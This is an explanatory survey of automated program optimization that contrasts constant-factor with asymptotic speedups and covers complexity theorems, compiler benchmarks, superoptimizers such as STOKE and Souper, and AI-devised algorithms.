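# Constant-factor and asymptotic speedups from automated program optimization: the historical record

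## What separates a constant-factor speedup from an asymptotic one?

Automated program optimization uses software to make other software run faster. Compilers, its oldest tools, translate source code into machine instructions and improve those instructions in the process. Superoptimizers search for the fastest or shortest code equivalent to a given fragment. Partial evaluators specialize a program for inputs the user already knows. In the 2020s language models also began to rewrite code, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems devised new algorithms for some of the oldest problems in computing.

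A constant-factor speedup makes a program faster by at most some fixed multiple, such as two, ten or a hundred, however large the input becomes. A tool can produce one by reducing the time each step takes. An asymptotic speedup changes how the number of steps grows with the input, so the gain grows without limit as the input gets larger. The record of how often automated tools have produced asymptotic speedups also bears on forecasts about AI that speeds up AI research.

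### Running time and big-O notation

Let n be the size of the input, such as the number of names in a list or digits in a number. A program's running time is then a function T(n), measured in seconds or elementary steps. Inputs of the same size can take different times, so T(n) is usually defined as the time for the slowest one.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, describes how the mathematician Jack Edmonds came in 1965 to judge algorithms by how their running time grows with the size of the problem. Edmonds had a method for pairing up as many points of a network as possible, but no word for what made it better than listing every possible pairing and picking the largest. Listing also gives the right answer, but the number of pairings grows exponentially with the size of the network. Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm "good" if some well-defined function of the problem's size bounds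 its running time at every size. His own method had a bound of n⁴.

Big-O notation is the standard way to write such bounds. T(n) = O(n²) means that there are constants C and n₀ such that T(n) is at most C·n² for all n ≥ n₀. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of a program that needs 0.5(n² + n) operations to sort n filenames. Big-O notation omits the n term, which adds only 0.1% at n = 1,000, and the factor of one half, because C can be any constant. The program's growth rate is therefore O(n²).

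A constant-factor speedup changes only the constant C, which big-O notation omits, while an asymptotic speedup lowers the growth rate. Sherry and Thompson point out that replacing an O(n) method with an O(log n) one gives a speedup of a factor of 2 at n = 4 and 4 at n = 16. At n = 1,000,000, the same change gives a factor of about 50,000.

Big-O gives only an upper bound, so an O(n²) program is also O(n³), and comparing two bounds means little unless both are tight. The bound also holds only for input sizes at or above some threshold n₀, which can be enormous.

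### A worked example

A program that compares every record in a file of n records with every other might take 10n² nanoseconds. One optimizer could tune the code until each comparison takes a tenth as long, reducing the time to n² nanoseconds. Another could replace the method with an n log n algorithm that has slower steps of 100 nanoseconds each, for a total of 100·n·log₂n nanoseconds.

| Records (n) | Original: 10n² | Tuned: n² | Replacement: 100·n·log₂n |
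|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.066 ms |
| 10,000 | 1 s | 0.1 s | 0.013 s |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2 s |

At a hundred records the tuned program is more than six times faster than the replacement, but at a million it is 500 times slower. The two take equal time when n² = 100·n·log₂n, or n = 100·log₂n, which happens at about 996 records. Above this crossover size, the algorithm with the lower growth rate is faster. For the untuned original the crossover is at about 59 records, so tuning raised it by a factor of seventeen. In general, every constant-factor speedup of an old method raises the input size at which a method with a lower growth rate becomes faster.

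Tuning also increases the input size a program can handle by less than the speedup suggests. A quadratic program that runs ten times faster can handle an input only 3.16 times larger (the square root of ten) in the same amount of time, while a program close to linear can handle one almost ten times larger. *Growth rates*, a section of an online textbook on data structures, explains that constant factors have no effect on the relative improvement from a faster computer, so tuning the code beforehand doesn't increase that improvement.

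Measured times behave much like the invented ones. The same textbook's *An Empirical Comparison of Sorting Algorithms* timed several sorting methods on a 2023 laptop. In Python, insertion sort, which is quadratic, took 0.88 seconds for 10,000 numbers and 82 seconds for 100,000. Merge sort, which is n log n, took 0.009 and 0.105 seconds. Moving insertion sort from Python to Java made it roughly 19 times faster, but insertion sort in Java still took 69 seconds for 400,000 numbers, while merge sort in Python sorted a million in 1.26 seconds.

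For the column *Algorithm Design Techniques*, first published in 1984, Jon Bentley compared two algorithms for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and set out to make their constant factors as unequal as possible. A cubic algorithm ran in finely tuned Fortran on a Cray-1 supercomputer and took 3N³ nanoseconds. A linear one ran in interpreted BASIC on a Radio Shack home computer and took 19,500,000N nanoseconds. The Cray's constant was 6.5 million times smaller, but the machine was faster only until N reached about 2,500, where both needed about fifty seconds. At a million elements, the Cray would have taken 95 years and the home computer 5.4 hours.

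### Crossovers that nobody reaches

Bentley concluded that constants hardly matter when comparing cubic, quadratic and linear algorithms, which is right because their growth rates are so far apart. When growth rates are close, constants can determine which algorithm is faster.

Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, but programmers have never agreed on its crossover size, the matrix size at which it becomes faster than the ordinary method. In the comments on *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010), Michael Mitzenmacher reported that students who programmed it every year found a crossover in the tens of rows. Another commenter replied that the ordinary method makes much better use of a modern chip's memory and parallel instructions. If that makes the ordinary method ten times faster, Strassen's method catches up only at 155,201 rows, where n^0.19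 reaches ten. Both commenters can be right, because the students compared Strassen's method with three plain nested loops rather than expert code. A crossover size depends on both programs and the machine, so a reported figure means little unless the program used for comparison is also identified.

Lipton wrote about the extreme case, the galactic algorithm, whose crossover size is so large that it is never the fastest choice in practice. He credits the name to Ken Regan. The replacement in the worked example would become galactic if each of its steps took one second instead of 100 nanoseconds. The crossover would then move to 35 billion records, and at that size either program would run for nearly 39,000 years.

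Real cases can be much more extreme. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Its running time grows more slowly than that of exhaustive search. But Recht reports that the algorithm itself runs exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 10^(10²⁵) variables, a number far larger than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

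An asymptotic speedup can also be too small to notice. The website Big O Speedrun, which tracks records of this kind, lists the first AI-devised improvement on the n log n bound for multiplying whole numbers. The improvement lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The speedup is asymptotic because it grows without limit as n increases, but even if each step took no longer than before, halving the time would require an n whose logarithm is about 2 raised to the power 6 × 10⁵⁴.

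Lipton saw value in galactic algorithms. One can refute a conjecture about what is possible or contain a technique that later makes a practical algorithm, and some have led to a series of improvements that ended in usable code. They are also less common among textbook algorithms than these examples suggest. Sherry and Thompson tried to reconstruct the full step counts, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in each of 113 families of problems. They succeeded for 65% of the families, and in those the improvement was almost the same with the constants as without. They concede that the other 35% may well be worse, since steps are often hardest to count in the algorithms with the largest constants. The AI results of 2026 look different. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) reviews a list of them and judges that most, though not all, appear galactic.

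### Where the two kinds blur

Whether a speedup is constant or asymptotic depends on what counts as the input. In the essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer describes a routine in a popular software library that counted how often each pair of French and English words appeared in matching sentences. For every pair, it searched all the sentences. With 30,000 words per language and 100,000 sentence pairs, this took 90 trillion checks. The programmer swapped the loops so that the code went through the sentences once and looked only at the words in them. With ten words per sentence, this took 10 million checks.

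The code became nine million times faster. If the vocabulary is fixed, both versions take time proportional to the number of sentences, so the speedup is a constant factor. If the vocabulary grows, the old version's running time grows with the square of the vocabulary size, while the new version's need not grow at all, so the speedup is asymptotic. The asymptotic description is more useful here because longer collections of text contain more distinct words, which is a fact about the texts that can't be determined from the code.

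The order of the input matters too. On 100,000 numbers already in order, the textbook's insertion sort took 0.003 seconds and its merge sort took 0.084, because insertion sort is quadratic only in bad cases and a sorted list is its best case. Good sorting programs use both methods. When merge sort handed lists of fewer than 20 items to insertion sort, the time to sort a million numbers in Python fell from 1.26 seconds to 1.00. This constant-factor gain comes from using the algorithm with the worse growth rate on lists short enough for it to be faster.

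Constant-factor speedups can be very large. *True Stories* reports that multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows took over two minutes with three plain Python loops and 40 milliseconds with the numerical library NumPy. NumPy was more than 3,000 times faster, mostly because it runs compiled code and uses memory carefully. If each step took the same time, switching from a quadratic to an n log n algorithm would need an input of about 46,500 items to give a 3,000-fold speedup.

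### Faster than what?

A speedup also needs a baseline. A gain is program-relative if it improves on the program the optimizer was given, and frontier-relative if it improves on the best algorithm known at the time. Replacing a naive sort with merge sort is an asymptotic program-relative gain, but not a frontier-relative one, because merge sort is already known.

Program-relative gains can still be large, since working software is often far from the best known algorithms. *True Stories* mentions an algorithm that Facebook published for estimating how close a person is to each friend. It took O(n⁴) time as written, and some thought reduced it to O(n²), a speedup of about 250,000 times for a user with 500 friends. The essay claims that growth-rate improvements in practice are either useless or give a speedup of a thousand times or more, with little in between. This claim rests on one programmer's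 experience, though it fits the arithmetic above.

The best known running time for a problem can change, so an algorithm that counts as a discovery one week may be routine the next. Bentley's largest-sum problem began with a cubic method and then a quadratic one. Michael Shamos found an n log n algorithm overnight, and he and Bentley thought it was probably the best possible. A few days later the statistician Jay Kadane heard the problem at a seminar and produced a linear algorithm within a minute. No algorithm can improve on linear time for this problem, because any correct program has to look at every number. The best known algorithm can also change quickly when machines are involved. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) note in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* that an AI system's August 2026 record for matrix multiplication lasted about two months.

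Theorists have proved that no algorithm for sorting by comparisons can improve on the best known growth rate. On problems with such a proof, an optimizer cannot make an asymptotic frontier-relative gain. It can still make an asymptotic program-relative gain when a program uses an algorithm with a higher growth rate.

### How much people supply

"Automated" covers quite different arrangements. An ordinary compiler works unaided on arbitrary programs, and the programmer does not have to explain what the code is for or what would count as better.

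A search like the one in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) requires more human input. Language models propose code and automated evaluators score it, but people choose the objective and supply the evaluator. Those choices affect which kind of speedup the search can find. In the worked example, an evaluator that timed candidates on 100 records would keep the tuned quadratic program and discard the n log n replacement, while one that timed them on 10,000 records would do the reverse. Neither score would show whether the growth rate had changed.

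Some models both devise an algorithm and prove its bound, so people need to supply little beyond the problem. A preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 proves that the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can be computed in about N·√(log N) operations, where the standard method uses N·log N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that these operations are gates in a theoretical circuit, each of which forms a weighted sum of two values. The proof covers input sizes that no benchmark could reach, but it gives no running time on any machine.

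To interpret a report that a system made a program faster, a reader needs to know whether the gain was measured against the original program or the best known algorithm, whether it stops at a fixed multiple or grows with the input, and whether anyone has inputs large enough to benefit. A compiler that turned a naive sort into merge sort would make an asymptotic gain that is useful on a thousand items, though merge sort has been known for decades. The multiplication algorithm of 2026 was also an asymptotic gain, and nobody had found it before, but it is not useful at any input size.

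## What do theorems allow an automatic optimizer to do?

An ideal optimizer would take any program and return the fastest one that does the same job. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have proved theorems about how close a real optimizer can come to this. Most of these theorems cover every possible program, including ones nobody would write, so they limit what an optimizer can guarantee more than what it can usually achieve.

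### Constant factors on paper and on real chips

One of the oldest results seems to promise more than any tool delivers. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved it in 1965 for the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square per step. Suppose a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in f(n) steps. Then for any ε > 0, however small, another Turing machine solves the same problem in at most

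ε·f(n) + 2n + 4

steps, in the version that Jones (1997) proves in *Computability and Complexity*. The last two terms mostly pay for reading the input. If f(n) grows faster than n, some machine is therefore almost twice as fast on large inputs, and another almost a thousand times as fast. This is the linear speedup theorem.

The new machine divides the old tape into groups of m = 6/ε symbols (rounded up) and treats each group as a single symbol of a larger alphabet. It then needs about six steps to do what the old machine did in m steps. Halving the running time requires groups of 12 symbols, which add 3¹², or 531,441, new symbols to a three-symbol alphabet. A hundredfold speedup requires groups of 600 and about 10²⁸⁶ new symbols.

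Constant-factor speedups are easy to get on a Turing machine because a step counts as one step however large the alphabet is, whereas a real chip handles a fixed number of bits per instruction. Jones points out that enlarging the alphabet amounts to changing the hardware, and that programmers know from daily experience that they can't halve the running time of every slow program. An optimizer can get a limited form of this speedup by packing several small numbers into one machine word, but the gain stops growing once the word is full.

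*Constant time factors do matter* (Jones 1993) shows that the linear speedup theorem is false for a simple programming language. Programs in this language have a single variable, which holds a tree of data, and each basic operation takes one unit of time. There is a constant b such that, for every a ≥ 1, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within time a·b·n but not within time a·n, where n is the size of the input.

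The proof constructs a problem that no program can solve within a·n steps. The problem is defined by a program that takes the text of any program p as input, runs p on that text for up to a·n steps, and gives the opposite answer. If some program solved the same problem within a·n steps, the constructed program, given that program's text, would run it to the end and return a different answer, which is a contradiction. The constructed program needs only b times as long because the language has an interpreter that slows every program by at most the same fixed factor.

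Hesselund and Dahl worked through the construction on a computer and found that b = 249 is large enough. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) later reduced this to 232. In *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, Blass and Gurevich proved the same kind of theorem for machines with ordinary arithmetic and directly addressable memory, which are much closer to real computers.

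For some programs in Jones's language, no optimizer can achieve a 232-fold speedup on all inputs. The 3,000-fold gain from replacing plain Python loops with NumPy does not contradict this, because the loops ran far slower than the machine allowed.

### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that "the fastest program" doesn't always exist, even if one ignores constant factors. Choose any computable function h, such as h(t) = 2^t. Then there is a problem for which every program p has a rival p′ that also solves it, with

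time of p on x ≥ h(time of p′ on x)

for all but finitely many inputs x. With h(t) = 2^t, wherever p takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps the rival takes at most 100. The rival has a faster rival of its own, and the sequence never ends.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft conclude in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971) that a faster computer gives no advantage on such a problem, because for any program on the fast machine, another program finishes sooner on the slow one.

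An optimizer can't exploit this endless supply of speedups, and the proof shows why. Blum's problem is again built from other programs. To find the answer for input n, one runs each program on a numbered list for a limited time, with more time for lower-numbered programs. One then takes the lowest-numbered program that finished in time, gives the opposite answer, and permanently crosses that program off the list. Every program that solves the problem must therefore exceed its time limit on almost all inputs.

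Since each program leaves the list at most once, there is some input size n₀ beyond which none of the first k programs will leave it. A faster solver can start from a table of the programs that left the list up to n₀ and skip the first k, which saves most of the work because those have the largest time limits. Such an n₀ and table exist for every k, but no general method can find them. Amir Ben-Amram notes in the chapter on this theorem in Jones's book that no algorithm can construct each faster program from the one before it.

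Blum's speedup theorem rules out defining an optimizer's job as "return the fastest program", because some input programs have no fastest equivalent. However, Blum's problems are artificial and have no practical use, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that not every computable function allows such speedups.

### Optimal algorithms that nobody can use

For many practical problems an algorithm with the best possible growth rate has been known since 1973. Leonid Levin found it for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding values that satisfy a logical formula. Levin's universal search runs all possible programs side by side, checks whatever they output, and stops at the first correct answer. A program p that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting bound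 on the total time for input x:

2^l · (time of p on x + time to check its answer)

This holds for every program p that solves the problem, including programs nobody has written. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on x, so if checking is no slower than solving, universal search's running time grows at the same rate as the best program's.

For a 1,000-bit program, which is 125 characters or perhaps two lines of code, the constant factor in universal search's time bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.07 × 10³⁰¹. If the program found and checked an answer in a nanosecond, the bound for universal search would be about 10²⁹² seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Ben-Amram remarks that, once Levin's algorithm exists, a hard-working algorithm designer can claim only to have saved a constant factor. An optimizer that returned universal search for every problem of this kind would produce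 asymptotically optimal programs that are too slow to use.

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge multiplier with a 5 and covers any problem with a formal specification, whether or not its answers are easy to check. It starts from a given program, which may be slow, and does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs. Whenever one proves that some program p always gives the same output as the original and runs within some time bound t, it records p and t.
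- It spends another 10% calculating what the recorded time bounds come to on the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80% it runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps in turn, switching whenever a better program turns up.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c

where s(x) is the time it takes to calculate the bound t(x), and c and d depend on p but not on x. Calculating a bound is usually quick, so for large inputs the first term dominates. If an algorithm exists that multiplies n-by-n matrices in proportion to n²·log n steps, and a proof of this exists too, Hutter's procedure already has that growth rate. Nobody needs to have found the algorithm or the proof.

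The overhead is now in the constants. The procedure must go through all shorter proofs before it finds the right one, so c is at least 40·2^(L+1) for a proof L bits long. Even for an unrealistically short proof of 1,000 bits, that minimum is nearly 10³⁰³ steps. The bound therefore guarantees a gain over a program that takes n² steps only when n is above about 3 × 10¹⁵¹, which makes the procedure a galactic algorithm. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants, and notes that researchers have used adapted forms of Levin's search on some difficult machine-learning problems despite its similar overhead.

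Blum's theorem doesn't contradict this result, because Hutter's procedure considers only programs that have a proof of correctness. In practice that excludes little, since designers usually prove that their algorithms work, but it does exclude Hutter's procedure itself. Proving the procedure correct within the same logical system would also prove that system consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So an optimizer that accepted only replacements proved equivalent in that system would have to reject the procedure.

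Hutter closes by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically produce programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. The evidence in 2002 suggested they would be slow, though he allowed that this might only reflect "our inability to do better".

### Why no optimizer is complete

Replacing a naive sort with merge sort requires recognizing that the code sorts. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it sorts. Rice's theorem also covers any other property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

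The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program sorts. To find out whether some program p stops on input e, one could write a new program that first runs p on e and then sorts a list. The new program sorts exactly when p stops, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step. The tool could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

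This limit applies even to simple optimizations. One of Jones's exercises is to show that no algorithm can always decide whether the body of a given loop will ever run, so no compiler can find all the useless code in every program.

Computer scientists jokingly call a related result the full employment theorem for compiler writers. A compiler that always produced the smallest equivalent program would reduce every program that runs forever without output to a one-instruction infinite loop. Checking the compiler's output for that loop would solve the halting problem, so no such compiler exists. Every correct compiler therefore leaves some program larger than necessary, and someone can always improve it by adding a rule for that program.

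The full employment theorem is about program size, but a similar argument works for growth rates. Given any program p with a fixed input, we can write a second program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them and then runs p for n steps. If p has stopped by then, the second program returns the sorted list. Otherwise, it returns the original list. If p never stops, the sorting is wasted, and returning the list immediately would be an asymptotic speedup. If p eventually stops, the second program must sort every long enough list, and no comparison sort has a running time that grows more slowly than n log n. A tool that could always determine whether an asymptotic speedup was available would therefore solve the halting problem.

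Compilers deal with undecidability by changing only code that they can analyse. They miss some improvements as a result, but a missed improvement doesn't make a program wrong. Rice's theorem allows a tool to recognize thousands of common ways to write a sort, but not every possible way.

### Where a lower bound ends the search

The proof that no comparison sort can have a lower growth rate than n log n is short. A list of n different items can start in n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and a correct program has to distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Hence 2^k ≥ n!, which means that in the worst case

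k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n·log₂n − 1.44n

Any comparison sort needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items. Merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million, so an optimizer that starts from it can save less than 3% of the worst-case comparisons. The optimizer can still make each comparison faster, but that speeds up the sort only by a constant factor.

The bound applies only to programs that learn about the items by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers of at most nine digits, a program can distribute them into ten piles by their last digit, collect the piles in order, and repeat for each remaining digit from right to left. This method, radix sort, makes nine passes over the list however long it is, so its running time is linear. An optimizer that knows the items are short numbers can therefore get an asymptotic speedup by replacing a comparison sort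 with radix sort. A lower bound limits asymptotic speedups only within one model of computation, and an optimizer that knows more about the data can sometimes switch to another.

Most problems have no lower bound this close to the best known algorithm, because such bounds are very hard to prove. For matrix multiplication, the simplest bound is n², the time needed to write down the n² entries of the answer. Some techniques, such as partial evaluation, also have limits of their own that don't apply to other tools.

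The theorems rule out an optimizer that always finds the best program, or that can always determine whether a better growth rate is possible, but they don't rule out one that lowers the growth rate of most programs people write. A programmer could tell from reading the code why the routine that searched every sentence for every pair of words was slow, and no theorem prevents a tool from detecting the same problem. How often automated tools detect such problems is an empirical question.

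## How much have compilers and superoptimizers sped programs up?

Programs spend most of their running time in loops, so optimizing compilers concentrate on them. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, give the example of a loop that doubles the number in each record of a linked list, where each record holds the memory address of the next. With optimization off, the compiler gcc turns the loop body into nine machine instructions, eight of which access memory. A standard optimizing compiler needs only three, which double the number, fetch the address of the next record, and check whether the list has ended.

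Most of this saving comes from register allocation. Registers are a small set of storage slots inside the processor, which it can access much faster than memory. The optimized code keeps its current list position in a register, while the unoptimized code keeps it in memory, reading it four times and writing it once on every pass through the loop.

Inlining replaces a function call with the function's own code, which saves the instructions that jump to the function and back. Vectorization uses instructions that handle several values at once. For example, a three-instruction sequence in Bansal and Aiken's paper adds up eight one-byte numbers that the original code added one at a time.

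Register allocation and inlining make each iteration of a loop faster but don't change the number of iterations. Vectorization reduces the number of iterations, but only by a factor equal to the number of values that fit in a register, which is fixed for a given chip. A few compiler optimizations, such as deleting a whole loop, can lower the growth rate of a program's running time, but compilers usually produce constant-factor speedups.

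### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, in which advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He assumed that optimization makes a program about four times faster and that researchers had worked on it for about 36 years, which gives two doublings of 18 years each.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested this with SPEC95, a standard set of programs for comparing computers, on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation. Scott took the optimized speeds from the manufacturer's best published results on a nearly identical machine, and measured the unoptimized speeds by compiling the programs with optimization switched off and averaging three runs.

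Optimization sped up eight programs that mostly use integers, such as a file compressor and a compiler, by an average factor of 3.3 (range 2.4 to 5.0). It sped up nine scientific programs that rely on floating-point arithmetic by an average factor of 8.1 (range 3.5 to 17.3). Scott spread these gains over the years from 1955 to 2000 and got about 2.8% a year for the integer programs and 4.9% for the scientific ones. Assuming that useful research began only in the mid-1960s raises the integer figure to 3.6%. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

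Some biases in the test understate the gain from optimization, and others overstate it. Even with optimization off, the manufacturer's C compiler replaced some short instruction sequences with better ones and compared the efficiency of alternative instructions, so the baseline was better than naive code. Scott accepted that this makes optimization look weaker, but pointed out that both techniques were already known by the mid-1960s. In the other direction, the manufacturer could choose different compiler settings for each program to get the best score. The unoptimized scientific programs were also compiled with a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so part of the factor of 8.1 may reflect a difference between compilers.

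In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) reject measuring compiler progress by comparing optimized with unoptimized code, because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. A proper test would compile the same programs for the same machine with old and new releases of a compiler. In their view, even 4% a year "likely overstates" the gains.

The programmer Arseny Kapoulkine reported a small test of this kind in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law* (2022). It compared two releases of the LLVM compiler, from 2010 and 2020, on a library of 8,500 lines that processes 3D models. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 1.5× over that period. The newer release typically produced code that ran 10–20% faster, but on two of the twelve algorithms in the main comparison its code was 4–5% slower. The newer release also took more than twice as long to compile the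 library with full optimization. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, and added that the interval was still growing.

Kapoulkine stressed that this was an evening's work on one library. The library's code was already carefully tuned by hand, which left a compiler less to improve than in an ordinary program. Kapoulkine also looked at four simple routines that seemed well suited to vectorization. The newer LLVM release could not vectorize any of them, and a recent gcc vectorized only one.

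None of these tests varied the input size, so they could not have distinguished a constant-factor speedup from an asymptotic one. Still, the size of the speedups fits the account above, in which compilers make each pass through a loop a few times faster.

Proebsting concluded that researchers should perhaps work on programmers' productivity instead of optimization. According to Scott, the computer scientist Bill Pugh replied that nobody would give up a 3.3-fold speedup, and that optimization itself makes programmers more productive because it lets them use high-level language features efficiently. For example, a programmer can write a loop as a chain of small, readable functions and rely on inlining to remove the overhead of calling them. Lopes and Regehr similarly argue that fast programs in high-level languages seem to require aggressive optimization. A benchmark can't measure this benefit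 if its source code stays the same, because the benefit comes from programmers writing different source code.

### Searching for the best code

A compiler improves code by applying rules that people wrote, and it has little time for each program. A superoptimizer searches for the best version of a short piece of code, which can take hours. The name comes from a 1987 paper by Massalin, *Superoptimizer*, which describes a tool that worked in three steps:

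1. List every possible program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on.
2. Run each program on a few test inputs and discard it if any answer differs from the original's.
3. Print the first program that passes every test, for a person to check.

One of Massalin's examples is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it. Most programmers would need eight, Massalin estimated, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no conditional jumps. It relies on the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records overflow from arithmetic:

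- Doubling x moves its sign into the carry flag.
- Subtracting a second register and the carry from that register leaves −1 there if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
- Negating the doubled x sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
- Doubling the second register and adding the carry gives −1, 0 or 1.

Test inputs made the search practical. An earlier version of the tool compared programs by converting them to logical formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second and was limited to programs of three instructions. With test inputs, the tool checked 50,000 a second. Finding a 12-instruction program still took several hours, even though Massalin usually restricted the search to a subset of the processor's instructions.

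The number of candidate sequences grows exponentially with length. On the x86 processors used in most PCs, Bansal and Aiken counted 5,453 possible single instructions, 29 million pairs and 162 billion triples. After they removed duplicates that differed only in register names, and instructions with more efficient equivalents, 3.1 billion triples remained. At their rate of 500,000 a second, one processor could go through these in under two hours. If the number grew by the same factor again, sequences of four would take about half a year.

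Their solution was to collect short instruction sequences from existing programs, search once for a faster equivalent of each, and store the pairs in a database that could then optimize any program in seconds. They also replaced Massalin's manual check with an automatic proof. A program called a SAT solver searched for an input on which the two sequences would give different results, and if none existed, the sequences were equivalent. The proof was necessary because some pairs passed every test without being equivalent.

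On six small array-processing loops, the database made gcc's optimized code 1.7 to 10 times faster. Some of the largest gains came from vector instructions, which gcc did not appear to use at the time. On full applications, the speedup was 1–5%, and less than 1% when Intel's compiler had produced the code.

### Denali, STOKE and Souper

Later superoptimizers tried to avoid listing every possible program. *Denali* (Joshi, Nelson and Randall, 2001) starts from the original code and a set of rules that preserve its meaning, such as a + b = b + a. It builds a compact structure representing all the versions these rules can produce, then searches for the fastest. Every candidate is correct as long as the rules are, but the tool can only find improvements that follow from the rules it is given.

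STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken introduced in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), makes random changes to a program and scores each version on correctness and speed. Giving up any guarantee of finding the best version lets it use a large part of the roughly 400 instructions of 64-bit x86 processors. On a multiplication routine called the Montgomery kernel, gcc's best code performed one 128-bit multiplication as four 64-bit ones and combined the results. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that used a single hardware instruction for the multiplication. No series of small improvements leads from gcc's version to this one, so a database of short replacements could not have produced it. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken also doubt that an expert would have thought to write the rule a tool like Denali would need to find it.

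*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) works inside a compiler, searching for improvements to LLVM's intermediate code, the form a program takes between source code and machine instructions. It picks an instruction that produces a whole number and traces back through everything that number depends on, stopping at function calls and values loaded from memory. It then looks for a faster way to compute the same number. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), Souper generates up to several hundred candidates, sends each to a solver for a proof of equivalence, and accepts a proven one only if its estimated running time is lower.

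In one example, a function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number depending on its remainder after division by 4, and returns the remainder of the sum. Souper proved that the answer is always 3 and replaced the calculation with that constant.

When Souper compiled LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 different improvements and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting compiler was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, for reasons Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain. Souper had sped up builds based on earlier LLVM releases. It has been more useful as a source of ideas, because developers of both LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler have manually added improvements it found.

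### AlphaDev

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that uses machine learning for this kind of search. AlphaDev writes a program one instruction at a time, as if playing a game, and scores points for the program's correctness in sorting test lists and for its speed. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the search towards promising instructions.

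AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, where the best human version had 18, and one that sorts five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it matched the human record of 28. One saving came from simplifying a step that computed the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the program only needed to compute the smaller of A and B.

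These gains were over the best existing routines, and LLVM's standard C++ library adopted routines based on this work. The new routines were up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000.

The improvement shrinks because a large sort uses these routines only after it has split the list into pieces of three, four or five items. The number of calls grows in proportion to n, while the splitting takes time proportional to n log n. As lists get longer, the small sorts therefore take up a smaller share of the total time, and the relative improvement approaches zero. The growth rate could not have improved, because no comparison sort can do better than n log n.

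Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a version that used STOKE-style random search. When both started from scratch, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs and the random search up to 31 trillion. But when the random search started from a nearly optimal sort, it found branchless programs that ran about as fast as AlphaDev's, and it needed less computation to find them. AlphaDev kept its advantage on programs with branches. The programs it found were still short sequences of instructions.

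### Why short fragments give only constant factors

All of these tools replace loop-free fragments of code, and the maximum gain from such replacements can be calculated. For example, the run of a 200-instruction program can be divided into stretches, with a new stretch starting at every jump back to the top of a loop and every function call. No stretch is longer than 200 instructions, because the program can't execute the same instruction twice without jumping back. If a tool replaces fragments correctly and changes nothing else, each loop still runs as many times as before, and each stretch still includes at least the instruction that ends it.

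The new program therefore executes at least one instruction for every 200 in the old one. If the slowest instruction takes 50 times as long as the fastest, the speedup can't exceed 200 × 50, or 10,000. Real gains are far smaller. The limit depends on the program and the processor, not on n.

Souper often proves that a value is constant, which lets other parts of the compiler remove code that is no longer needed. This is the one way around the limit, because the speedup can be asymptotic if that code includes a loop. But the speedup then comes from the compiler's ability to delete the loop.

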